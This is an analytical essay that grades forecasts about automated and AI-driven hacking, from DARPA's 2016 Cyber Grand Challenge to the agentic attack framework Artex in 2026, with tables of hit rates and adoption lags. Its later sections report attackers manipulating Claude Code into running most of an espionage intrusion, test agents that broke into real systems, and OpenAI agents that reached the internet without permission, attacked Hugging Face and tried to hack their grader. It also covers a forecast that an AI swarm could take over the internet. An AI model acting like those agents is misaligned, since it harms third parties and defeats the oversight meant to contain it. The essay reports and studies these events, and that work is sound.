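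OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was early. All four misuses it listed have since appeared in OpenAI's own reports. But the first of those reports came out in 2024, after the models had become much better and ChatGPT had made them easy to use. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months could not have prevented misuse that came about five years later.

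## Did the forecast of AI that hacks on its own come true?

Forecasts of software that would carry out an entire attack, rather than just help a criminal write phishing emails, are older than ChatGPT. Several date from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven of more than 100 teams reached the final. Each had spent two years building a system that searched programs for vulnerabilities, exploited them in its rivals' copies and patched its own. Nobody could help the systems during the game. They ran on supercomputers with no network connection, and their only data link to the outside was a disc-changing robot.

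Scores depended on attack, defence and availability, meaning whether a system's services kept working. Availability multiplied the other points, so a patch that closed a hole but broke the service could greatly reduce the score. Over 96 rounds the systems wrote 421 pieces of security software, according to Communications of the ACM. One system found a version of a bug in the mail program Sendmail that was so hard to detect automatically that researchers had published papers on why. The winner, Mayhem, came from a company led by David Brumley, who had worked on turning patches into exploits in 2008. Mayhem then entered the hacking tournament for humans at the same conference and finished last of 15.

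Mike Walker, who ran the contest, expected it to help defenders. DARPA (2016) quoted him as confident that it would hasten the day when attackers lose their "inherent advantage". He also asked the audience to imagine networks on which a zero-day did not guarantee a break-in, and told them "It's coming", according to *DARPA*, a US Department of Defense article on the event. He gave no date, and he admitted that the prototypes worked only on a very simple operating system and that the bugs they found were less complex than real ones.

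The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned on the day of the final that it expected tools that would "automatically write and launch exploits". It could also imagine a modern version of the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988. The new worm would discover new zero-days as it spread.

EFF's economic argument has held up best. In 2016 a hacker might have needed days or weeks to break into an unpopular model of internet-connected thermostat, and would have gained control of only a few devices of little use. A tool that found and exploited flaws on its own would make such devices worth attacking, and many of them could not be patched. EFF also wanted researchers to ask what would happen if one of their tools escaped onto the public internet.

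Two weeks later, Engadget's *Hacking and AI* (2016) called the warning "histrionic" and said it was probably too early to worry about Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The criticism was unfair to EFF, which had written that the contest's tools posed little danger as they were and that the research should continue. But Engadget was right about the timing, since nine years passed before anyone documented an intrusion run largely by AI.

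### Two forecasts with five-year horizons

In February 2018, 26 researchers published a much broader forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It covered technology that already existed or was "plausible in the next 5 years", meaning by February 2023. The researchers did not predict that attackers would be using all of it by then, and they warned that some of their scenarios might never happen. The group included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, and Rebecca Crootof, who made her bet about a viral deepfake a few months later.

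On hacking, Brundage and colleagues mainly claimed that AI would "alleviate" the trade-off between scale and effectiveness, which is weaker than claiming AI would end it. An attacker could either send the same crude email to a million people and fool very few of them, or spend skilled labour researching one person and writing a convincing message. The researchers expected AI to take over much of that labour, so that effective attacks would also become common.

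A simple calculation shows why cheaper labour matters even if AI is no better at hacking than a person. An attack is worth making when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the target is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of trying. Suppose that p is one in ten. If the labour costs $500, only targets worth more than $5,000 are worth attacking. If AI does the same work for 50 cents, a target worth a little over $5 is enough.

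IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites for $50, or less than 50 cents per site. The $50 presumably covers only the AI and not the hacker's own time, so his true cost per site was higher, though still far below the cost of a skilled person's labour.

Brundage and colleagues also cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that someone would use AI for attacks within 12 months. Nobody seems to have documented such an attack by the deadline. Nearly five years later, *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (Aksela, Marchal and colleagues, 2022) still found little evidence of AI in real attacks, apart from fake voices and faces.

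Aksela and colleagues worked for the security company WithSecure and wrote their assessment for Finland's transport and communications agency. It came out on 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT. They predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become more widespread among less skilled attackers within five years, and they gave a timetable:

| Period | What attackers would use AI for |
|---|---|
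| By December 2024 | Impersonation, tailored phishing, stealing passwords |
| By December 2027 | Gathering information, avoiding detection, finding vulnerabilities |
| After December 2027 | Planning whole campaigns, adapting to the target, malware that acts on its own |

The forecast put planning last because it assumed the AI would run inside the malware on the victim's computer. A model capable of planning would be too large to run there, and its size could expose it. The forecast also assumed that attackers lacked good data for training a model to attack computer systems. Attackers got around the first obstacle by using a model on an AI company's servers to direct the intrusion. They got around the second because general-purpose models turned out to have enough hacking knowledge already.

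CIR Magazine's *AI security innovations need to keep pace with cyber attacks* reported that within five years attackers would probably develop AI that could plan and execute campaigns. This contradicted the timetable in the assessment the article was covering, but the article's accidental forecast came true.

### The campaign of 2025

Some early use of AI probably went unseen. As Aksela and colleagues pointed out, attackers run AI on their own systems, which investigators can seldom examine, and attacks improved by AI look much like other attacks. No serious evidence supported rumours that AI had controlled an attack on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

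Much better evidence came in November 2025 with Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

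People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions to its model, which is much better evidence than investigators usually have. But outsiders can't check the estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work. That estimate also doesn't reflect how much each task mattered. Choosing the targets takes a person only a few minutes, but it determines the purpose of the campaign.

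### What the incident counts measure

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public ledger of attacks since 2023 in which someone used AI or credible reports suspect it. The security writer Daniel Miessler built it from published reports. It separates attacks in which AI assisted a person from those in which AI did attack work, either semi-autonomously or on its own:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI only assisted | AI did attack work |
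|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 (45%) |

These are counts of published reports, so they rise when more people look for AI in attacks, even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. One announcement can also add several entries. Five of the 27 attacks for 2024 come from a single announcement that February, in which Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups. Of all 289 entries, 201 have only one independent publisher as a source, and 33 have only weak evidence that AI was involved. The ledger also includes attacks other than hacking. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, and the 2024 entries include the Arup fraud.

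Growing attention to AI probably can't explain the last column on its own. If people had simply become keener to report AI, both kinds of attack should have grown at a similar rate. Instead, attacks that AI assisted rose by about half from 2025 to 2026, while attacks in which AI did attack work rose sixfold. Publishers may find the second kind more newsworthy, which could explain some of the difference, but that preference would have to be very strong to explain the rise from none in 2024 to 79 in 2026. An increase also fits what government agencies have reported. Fully autonomous attacks are still uncommon, making up only 25 of the 289 cases.

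The ledger leaves out attacks without AI, so it can't show what share of all attacks involve AI. CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* reports that experts predicted in August 2024 that generative AI would be involved in 17% of cyberattacks and data leaks by 2027. This forecast is unusually precise, but checking it would require investigators to examine a representative sample of attacks and recognise which ones involved AI, and both are difficult.

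### Artex

Artex is an agentic attack framework. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents built on a large language model plan and carry out most of the steps of the intrusion. Like Metasploit, it is a tool for penetration testers that anyone could download for free.

The account Autumn-27 released Artex in August 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. Li announced on 8 October that malicious people were abusing the tool, so the abuse began within ten weeks of its release. He denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took Artex down.

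By then, removal could achieve little. The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition were still spreading. The security company Censys had found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles open to the internet, and there were probably many more behind firewalls. Like SATAN's download count in 1995, this figure measures availability better than harm, because some of the consoles may belong to legitimate testers and one console can be used for many attacks.

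The harm is clearer in individual cases. Attackers used Artex against banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, causing national scandals in both countries. Microsoft linked Artex to Chinese state-backed hackers who attacked ConnectWise, a company whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. Amazon described an operation that stole access to AI models, so that someone else paid the small cost of running them, and used the models to run its search for more credentials.

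Artex works with almost any language model. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and capable and did not obviously restrict users who presented their work as penetration testing. Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos therefore did not hinder most of these attackers.

Unlike Metasploit, Artex can also choose the next step, using a language model. The Swedish program Lore could choose well too, but its code is not public, while Artex's was available to everyone on GitHub.

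Most open-source AI attack tools have not appeared in known attacks. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, counted 154 such tools, of which 14 had appeared in real attacks and 7 in confirmed breaches. Someone who predicted at each tool's release that attackers would use it would so far have been wrong about roughly nine in ten, though right that tools of this kind were dangerous.

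### The FBI and the NCSC on the same attacks

The FBI's alert said that Artex let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. It also said that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (an administrator's level of control) in under three hours.

Eleven days later, the NCSC sounded calmer in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and named Artex and five similar frameworks. But none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were "new or novel", and the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker didn't already have (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

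The two accounts are compatible because the FBI was writing mainly about who can attack and how fast, and the NCSC about what attackers exploit. AI agents can search exhaustively with little human effort, so they find old mistakes that a person would not have had time to look for. The FBI noted that Artex was good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. According to the NCSC, a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. EFF's argument about thermostats also applies to these neglected business systems.

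It also resembles a forecast by Sauli Pahlman of Finland's national cyber security centre. He expected AI to increase the scale of attacks even if it created no completely new kinds, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Artificial intelligence will shape future cyberattacks*. Aksela and colleagues had gone further, writing that conventional attacks would become obsolete, but so far AI has mostly made them cheaper.

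The FBI's claim about beginners is stronger than the published evidence. In its alert, the FBI explains how Artex could help a beginner, but several of the known users were state-backed groups, and nobody has counted how many users were beginners. The NCSC's comparison was with a "typical" attacker, so it doesn't show how much a beginner gains.

The NCSC also found that the frameworks make so many attempts that defenders can easily detect them, although later frameworks may be quieter. This noise may also exaggerate the rise, because an agency is more likely to record a noisy attack than a careful one.

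Walker's hope for defenders looks much further from being realised than it did in 2016. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. In September 2026 the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* stated that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can break things and still succeed, while a defender's agent that breaks a service causes the same harm as an attack. This problem had already appeared in the Cyber Grand Challenge, where even Mayhem had trouble keeping its services running.

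In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* took a more urgent tone. It discussed the progress of the most advanced models, whereas the November findings covered attacks that had already happened, often with cheaper models. The December publication could therefore be a warning that the November findings will not stay true for long.

### Agents that attacked without orders

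EFF's question about a tool escaping onto the internet also became practical in 2026. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests set up by the security company Irregular. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

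*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) recounts the most alarming incident, in which agents inside OpenAI reached the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The economic damage was minimal. Brundage and colleagues could not have included this in their 2018 forecast, because they had deliberately restricted it to attacks that people intend.

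The Hugging Face incident led Amodei (2026) to warn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within 6–12 months by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was describing a swarm more capable than OpenAI's agents, with a similar disregard for what people wanted. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, roughly twenty times that of WannaCry and NotPetya combined.

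The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, the same date as *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), so the window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. Amodei forecast only what a swarm could do, so if no botnet has taken over the internet by September 2027, that won't prove him wrong.

A fair test would therefore have to measure capability. Independent evaluators could build a sealed network of many thousands of machines, with the same mix of up-to-date and neglected systems as the internet, and have human defenders try to remove intruders. By 12 September 2027, the evaluators would release a swarm of the most capable agents available. Amodei's forecast would be right if the swarm controlled more than half the machines and still held them after 30 days, and wrong if it fell well short. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but a test needs some such numbers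 because "the entire internet" can't be meant literally. A copy of the internet would also be imperfect, since Lore did well partly because its test network resembled networks it already had information about. A real takeover on this scale would settle the question without a test.

Amodei made the forecast while arguing that companies should slow down. If they do, the swarm he described may not exist by September 2027, and its absence would then be weak evidence about whether he was right to worry.

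Two other recent forecasts are easier to grade wrongly. In March 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic was privately telling US officials that Mythos made large-scale attacks much more likely that year. AI-run attacks did increase, but the known ones mostly used other models, and Anthropic restricted Mythos partly to prevent the attacks it had predicted. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Attackers have already used Artex against energy and healthcare organisations elsewhere, and a single minor case in Britain could make this forecast true. The forecast would be better if it specified how much disruption should count.

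### Grades

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (2016): attackers lose their advantage and zero-days no longer guarantee success | Miss | Attackers still exploit dozens of zero-days a year, and the NCSC expects AI to favour attackers for now |
| EFF (2016): tools will write and launch exploits by themselves | Partial hit | Right, but with no date |
| EFF (2016): a worm could find its own zero-days as it spreads | Open | No known case, and EFF said only that it could imagine one |
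| Engadget (2016): too early to worry | Partial hit | Right for about nine years, but with no date |
| Black Hat attendees (2017): attacks with AI within 12 months | Miss | No documented case by the deadline |
| Brundage and colleagues (2018): AI eases the trade-off between scale and effectiveness | Partial hit | Phishing trials and the 2026 attacks support it, but it had no size and most of the evidence came after 2023 |
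| Aksela and colleagues (2022): AI-enabled attacks spread to less skilled attackers by December 2027 | Partial hit | The FBI and some 2025 cases support it, but it had no size |
| Aksela and colleagues (2022): campaigns that AI plans are more than five years away | Miss | The first came within three years |
| Pahlman (about 2022): more scale, no completely new kinds of attack | Partial hit | This matches the NCSC's findings, but it had no size or clear date |
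| Experts whom CFR cited (2024): generative AI in 17% of attacks by 2027 | Open | The date has not arrived, and nobody measures the share |
| Anthropic (March 2026): Mythos makes large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026 | Open | Anthropic restricted the model, so nobody can test the warning |
| Amodei (September 2026): a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet in 6–12 months | Open | The window closes on 12 September 2027 |
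| NCSC (November 2026): AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years | Open | The window closes in November 2028 |

The second grade for Aksela and colleagues is the most debatable, because people chose the targets in the 2025 campaign and a strict reader could say that AI did not plan it. In the same passage, they ruled out intelligent, self-spreading worms "any time soon", and nobody has reported one yet.

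## How often did the forecasts come true, and after how long?

The 68 forecasts cover tools from SATAN in 1995 to the AI agents of 2026. Four were hits, 24 were partial hits, 21 were misses and 19 are still open. In the table, a "warning" is a forecast that attackers would gain something or that a threat would last, and a "reassurance" is a forecast that little would change or that few attackers would benefit. The others mostly concern benefits to defenders.

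The last column gives the adoption lag, the time from a tool's public release to its measured, widespread use in attacks. A plus sign means the tool hasn't reached that point yet. A dash means nobody measured when use became widespread, or the forecast wasn't about one released tool. Most of the NCSC's 2024 judgements had no date of their own, so the table uses the whole assessment's two-year horizon for those.

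| Tool | Forecaster and forecast | Made | Horizon | Kind | Grade | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Parker: internet wrecked | 1995 | None | Warning | Miss | 31+ years |
| SATAN | Cubbage (or the Oakland Tribune) and Higgins: a weapon for children | 1995 | None | Warning | Miss | 31+ years |
| SATAN | CERT: danger to unfixed sites | 1995 | None | Warning | Open | 31+ years |
| SATAN | Farmer: serious damage to some | 1995 | None | Warning | Open | 31+ years |
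| SATAN | Quittner: another Michelangelo | 1995 | 1995 | Reassurance | Hit | 31+ years |
| SATAN | Klaus: few hackers use it | 1995 | None | Reassurance | Partial hit | 31+ years |
| SATAN | Farmer and Venema: owners fix systems | 1995 | None | Other | Miss | 31+ years |
| Firesheep | Butler: sites encrypt everything | 2010 | None | Other | Partial hit | 16+ years |
| Metasploit | Lindstrom: few serious users | 2004 | None | Other | Miss | – |
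| Metasploit | Lindstrom: harm by beginners | 2004 | None | Warning | Open | – |
| Metasploit | Forrester: attacks explode | 2004 | None | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| Metasploit | Fendley: noticeable increase | 2004 | A few months | Warning | Open | – |
| Metasploit | Northcutt: no real change | 2004 | None | Reassurance | Miss | – |
| Metasploit | Moore: faster patching | 2004 | None | Other | Miss | – |
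| Shodan | Bejtlich: it disappears | 2009 | None | Other | Miss | – |
| AutoSploit | Morales: rash of attacks | 2018 | None | Warning | Miss | 8+ years |
| AutoSploit | Niemela: little change | 2018 | None | Reassurance | Partial hit | 8+ years |
| Exploit kits | IBM: kits spread | 2007 | 2007 | Warning | Partial hit | 1 year |
| Exploit kits | Trilling: more victims | 2011 | None | Warning | Partial hit | 1 year |
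| Exploit kits | Grier and colleagues: kits replace each other | 2012 | None | Warning | Partial hit | 1 year |
| Exploit kits | Tech Monitor: Angler stays | 2016 | None | Warning | Miss | 1 year |
| Exploit kits | Cisco: less use of Flash | 2016 | None | Other | Partial hit | 1 year |
| Exploit kits | Biasini: kits return | 2016 | None | Warning | Miss | 1 year |
| Exploit kits | Proofpoint: more kits | 2016 | None | Warning | Open | 1 year |
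| Patch-based exploits | Brumley and colleagues: mass break-ins | 2008 | None | Warning | Miss | 18+ years |
| Patch-based exploits | Errata Security: little time saved | 2008 | None | Reassurance | Partial hit | 18+ years |
| Bug-finding | Garfinkel and Dafoe: attackers gain first | 2019 | None | Other | Open | – |
| AI bug-finding | NCSC: patch wave | 2026 | None | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| AI bug-finding | The PHP Foundation: easier access | 2026 | None | Warning | Partial hit | – |
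| AI bug-finding | Whittaker: mass hacking | 2026 | None | Warning | Miss | – |
| AI bug-finding | Gallagher: attacks on other devices | 2026 | None | Warning | Open | – |
| Deepfakes | Chesney and Citron: elections | 2018–19 | None | Warning | Miss | Up to 2 years |
| Deepfakes | Chesney and Citron: fraud | 2018 | None | Warning | Partial hit | Up to 2 years |
| Deepfakes | Chesney and Citron: sexual abuse | 2018 | None | Warning | Partial hit | Up to 2 years |
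| Deepfakes | Crootof: two million views | 2018 | End of 2018 | Warning | Miss | Up to 2 years |
| Deepfakes | Schiff: polluted election | 2019 | 2020 | Warning | Open | Up to 2 years |
| Deepfakes | Nisos: no widespread use | 2019 | 2020 | Reassurance | Hit | Up to 2 years |
| Deepfakes | Kapoor and Narayanan: no apocalypse | Before 2024 | None | Reassurance | Partial hit | Up to 2 years |
| Deepfakes | Deloitte: $40 billion in fraud | 2024 | 2027 | Warning | Open | Up to 2 years |
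| GPT-2 | OpenAI: four misuses | 2019 | None | Warning | Miss | 7+ years |
| Text generators | OpenAI: cheaper fake content | 2019 | None | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| GPT-3 | CSET: more output per propagandist | 2021 | None | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| GPT-3 | CSET: flood of messages | 2021 | None | Warning | Open | – |
| ChatGPT | BlackBerry's respondents: one credited attack | 2023 | January 2024 | Warning | Partial hit | – |
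| WormGPT | Its seller: crime for anyone | 2023 | None | Warning | Miss | 3+ years |
| AI in general | NCSC: more and worse attacks | 2024 | January 2026 | Warning | Open | – |
| AI in general | NCSC: old methods, improved | 2024 | 2025 | Reassurance | Hit | – |
| AI in general | NCSC: better social engineering | 2024 | January 2026 | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| AI in general | NCSC: sophisticated uses stay with experts | 2024 | January 2026 | Reassurance | Miss | – |
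| AI in general | NCSC: most advanced uses unlikely yet | 2024 | 2025 | Reassurance | Hit | – |
| AI in general | NCSC: faster analysis of stolen data | 2024 | January 2026 | Warning | Open | – |
| AI in general | NCSC: novices add to ransomware | 2024 | January 2026 | Warning | Open | – |
| AI in general | NCSC: malware help for capable groups only | 2024 | January 2026 | Reassurance | Miss | – |
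| AI in general | NCSC: better tools on sale | 2024 | No end date | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| AI in general | NCSC: harder to patch in time | 2024 | January 2026 | Warning | Open | – |
| AI hacking | Walker: attackers lose their advantage | 2016 | None | Other | Miss | – |
| AI hacking | EFF: tools write and launch exploits | 2016 | None | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| AI hacking | EFF: worm with its own zero-days | 2016 | None | Warning | Open | – |
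| AI hacking | Engadget: too early to worry | 2016 | None | Reassurance | Partial hit | – |
| AI hacking | Black Hat attendees: AI attacks | 2017 | 12 months | Warning | Miss | – |
| AI hacking | Brundage and colleagues: scale without loss of quality | 2018 | February 2023 | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| AI hacking | Aksela and colleagues: less skilled users | 2022 | December 2027 | Warning | Partial hit | – |
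| AI hacking | Aksela and colleagues: no AI-planned campaigns yet | 2022 | December 2027 | Reassurance | Miss | – |
| AI hacking | Pahlman: more scale, nothing new | About 2022 | None | Warning | Partial hit | – |
| AI hacking | Experts whom CFR cited: 17% of attacks | 2024 | 2027 | Warning | Open | – |
| Mythos | Anthropic: large attacks likelier | 2026 | End of 2026 | Warning | Open | – |
| AI hacking | Amodei: a swarm could take the internet | 2026 | September 2027 | Warning | Open | – |
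| AI hacking | NCSC: attacks on infrastructure | 2026 | November 2028 | Warning | Open | – |

### The base rate

Without the open cases, 49 forecasts remain. Four of them were hits, or 8%. Hits and partial hits together make 28, or 57%.

Raw shares can mislead when there are few cases. If none of three forecasts came true, for example, it would be rash to conclude that such forecasts never do. A common correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the rate as

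(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of successes and n the number of cases. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The formula follows from treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start, then averaging the rates according to how well each explains the results. For hits it gives 5/51, or 10%. For hits and partial hits it gives 29/51, or 57%.

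The brackets below show where the true rate would lie with 95% probability on the same assumptions:

| Forecasts counted | Decided cases | Hits | Hits and partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 10% (3–19%) | 57% (43–70%) |
| All, with the two most disputable grades changed to open | 47 | 10% (3–20%) | 59% (45–72%) |
| One vote for each family of tools | 8 | 15% (1–42%) | 59% (29–85%) |
| Warnings only | 29 | 3% (0–12%) | 58% (41–75%) |

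The most disputable grades are the misses for Northcutt in 2004 and for Aksela and colleagues' second forecast in 2022, but changing them makes little difference. A generous grader could also count the NCSC's two misses as hits, which would raise the number of hits from four to six.

Merging related forecasts matters more, because forecasts about one tool tend to succeed or fail together. The third row sorts the tools into eight families: SATAN, Firesheep, attack frameworks (with Shodan and AutoSploit), exploit kits, bug-finding, deepfakes, text generators and AI hacking. Each family counts as one case, scored by the share of its decided forecasts that succeeded. Deepfakes, with four successes in six, count as two-thirds of a success. The estimate of how often forecasters were right about direction hardly changes, but its range widens to between a third and four-fifths.

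Even the 57% share of hits and partial hits overstates accuracy, because the partial hits include undated forecasts, which have unlimited time to come true. The share would fall to 41% if all 19 open forecasts eventually failed, and rise to 69% if they all came true. Only about five of them are open because a deadline hasn't arrived or more time needs to pass. The rest are open mainly because nobody collected the evidence, or because precautions made the warning impossible to test.

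All four full hits were reassurances, partly because a reassurance is easier to get completely right. Someone who predicts that little will happen by a certain date is already predicting a size, roughly zero, but someone who predicts a rise has to guess how large it will be. Of the decided cases, 9 of 13 reassurances and 17 of 29 warnings were at least partly right. With so few cases, that difference is too small to show that the calmer forecasters were better.

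### Direction, size and date

The forecasts were most often right about direction, which 28 of the 49 predicted correctly. Only 14 gave a date or period, and eight of those were right about it, so the dates were about as reliable as the directions. But five of the 14 come from a single NCSC assessment, so the dated forecasts are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

The dated forecasts were either too early or too late. Black Hat attendees expected AI attacks too early, and most of the evidence for Brundage and colleagues' five-year forecast appeared after the five years had ended. AI-planned campaigns came sooner than Aksela and colleagues expected.

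The forecasts were weakest on size. Only about six contain a figure for it, and four of those are still unresolved. The other two, Lindstrom's forecast of about ten serious Metasploit users and Crootof's forecast of two million views, were wrong.

### How long attackers took to adopt each tool

Attackers clearly use Metasploit and ChatGPT, but nobody measured when that use became widespread. For these ten tools, there is enough evidence to give the lag before widespread use or to say that it hasn't happened yet. Most of these lags are upper limits, because they run to the first good measurement and use may have spread earlier.

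| Tool | Public release | Widespread use in attacks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | April 1995 | None measured | 31+ years |
| MPack (exploit kit) | 2006 | June 2007 | About 1 year |
| Blackhole (exploit kit) | 2010 | Spring 2012 | About 2 years |
| Firesheep | October 2010 | None measured | 16+ years |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | About 2020 | Up to 8 years |
| Deepfakes | About 2018 | 2019, for sexual abuse | Up to 2 years |
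| AutoSploit | January 2018 | None measured | Nearly 9 years so far |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | None measured | 7+ years |
| WormGPT | 2023 | None measured | 3+ years |
| Artex | August 2026 | October 2026 | 2–3 months |

The date for Cobalt Strike comes from Help Net Security, which reported that the tool had led Mandiant's malware list for five years in a row before 2025. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reported that one group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. A similar framework, Cairn, appeared in 25 operations in August and September.

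The median of the five completed lags is two years, but it leaves out the five tools that, as far as anyone can tell, attackers have not widely adopted. The lags for those tools are unknown but must be longer than the time that has already passed, and the calculation should use that information.

Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, faced the same difficulty with the lifetimes of secret zero-days, since nobody knew how long those still "alive" would last. The usual solution is to go forward in time and ask, at each adoption, what share of the tools still under observation remained unadopted:

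1. After two years, attackers had adopted four of the ten tools, so 60% were still waiting.
2. WormGPT drops out of the count after three years and GPT-2 after seven, because nobody knows what will happen to them later.
3. At eight years, four tools remain under observation and attackers adopt one, Cobalt Strike. The share still waiting falls to 60% × 3/4 = 45%.

The share first falls below half at eight years, so the median lag is about eight years instead of two. Ten tools are too few to make that figure reliable, but it shows how much the estimate depends on counting tools that attackers haven't yet used. Counting them matters even more for AI, because Miessler found 14 of 154 open-source AI attack tools in real attacks. Looking at Artex and ignoring the other 140 would make adoption seem much faster than it usually is.

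Artex has the shortest lag in the table, but this doesn't show that lags are shrinking. If the five finished lags had come in random order, the newest would have been the shortest one time in five. Artex also attracted attention because it spread so fast. A recent tool can only have a finished lag if that lag is short, because a tool that came out in 2024 and won't spread until 2030 still looks like it has no effect.

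*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) avoids this bias for vulnerabilities by counting only exploitation within a fixed period after publication. The same rule would work for tools. Someone could list every AI attack tool released in 2026 and compare the share that attackers widely adopted within a year with the same share for earlier tools. Without that comparison, ten tools are not enough evidence to settle the question.

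### Time-to-exploit

Vulnerabilities provide far more cases than tools do. Mandiant and its parent company Google have tracked the average time-to-exploit, counted from the patch to the first known attack, since 2018. Information Security Buzz gives the middle of the series:

| Period | Average time-to-exploit | Zero-days among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% |
| To early 2021 | 44 days | – |
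| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

The 2023 average is based on 138 flaws, 97 of them zero-days and 41 n-days (flaws that attackers first exploited after a fix existed), according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The dates are rough because victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains, so the first attack may have been earlier.

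Because the average combines zero-days and n-days, it can fall without anyone exploiting patches faster. If w is the share of zero-days, z their average time (a negative number) and d the average for n-days, then

average = w × z + (1 − w) × d

If attackers exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch on average and n-days 40 days after it, then with equal numbers of each, the overall average is 10 days after the patch. If zero-days rise to 70%, the average becomes 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 40 = −2 days, even though defenders have as long as before to install a patch. The average also falls when vendors take longer to fix zero-days.

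The rising share of zero-days probably can't explain the whole fall, though. It rose by only 12 percentage points between 2018–19 and 2023, while the average fell by 58 days. For that rise alone to cause the fall, the averages for zero-days and n-days would have to differ by about 480 days (58 / 0.12). Mandiant also found that attackers were exploiting n-days sooner.

Part of the fall may also come from a change in which flaws the analysts counted. Mandiant's *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, including some that attackers first exploited many years after the patch. One seven-year delay adds 43 days to an average of 60 flaws. The 2023 set included only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not contain such a delay. Unless Mandiant excluded these long delays from the 63-day figure, the change in flaws counted explains some of the fall.

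Other series also fall, but they disagree about the level:

| Series | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, average | 63 days | −7 days |
| Flashpoint, average | 745 days | 44 days |
| Zero Day Clock, median | 771 days | 0 days |

The security company Flashpoint counts more than 80% of exploited flaws as n-days, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*, while Mandiant's analysts put the share at 30% in 2023. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) analysed the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset of 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) objected that the Clock's website defined the interval it measures in two ways, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with the availability of an exploit. He added that hardly anyone was cataloguing exploited flaws in 2018. Jericho works on Flashpoint's rival database, but both objections are sound.

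The Clock also omits recent flaws that attackers will exploit later, so it understates their median time to exploit. By July 2026, attackers had had about eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018, but at most 18 months to exploit one from 2025.

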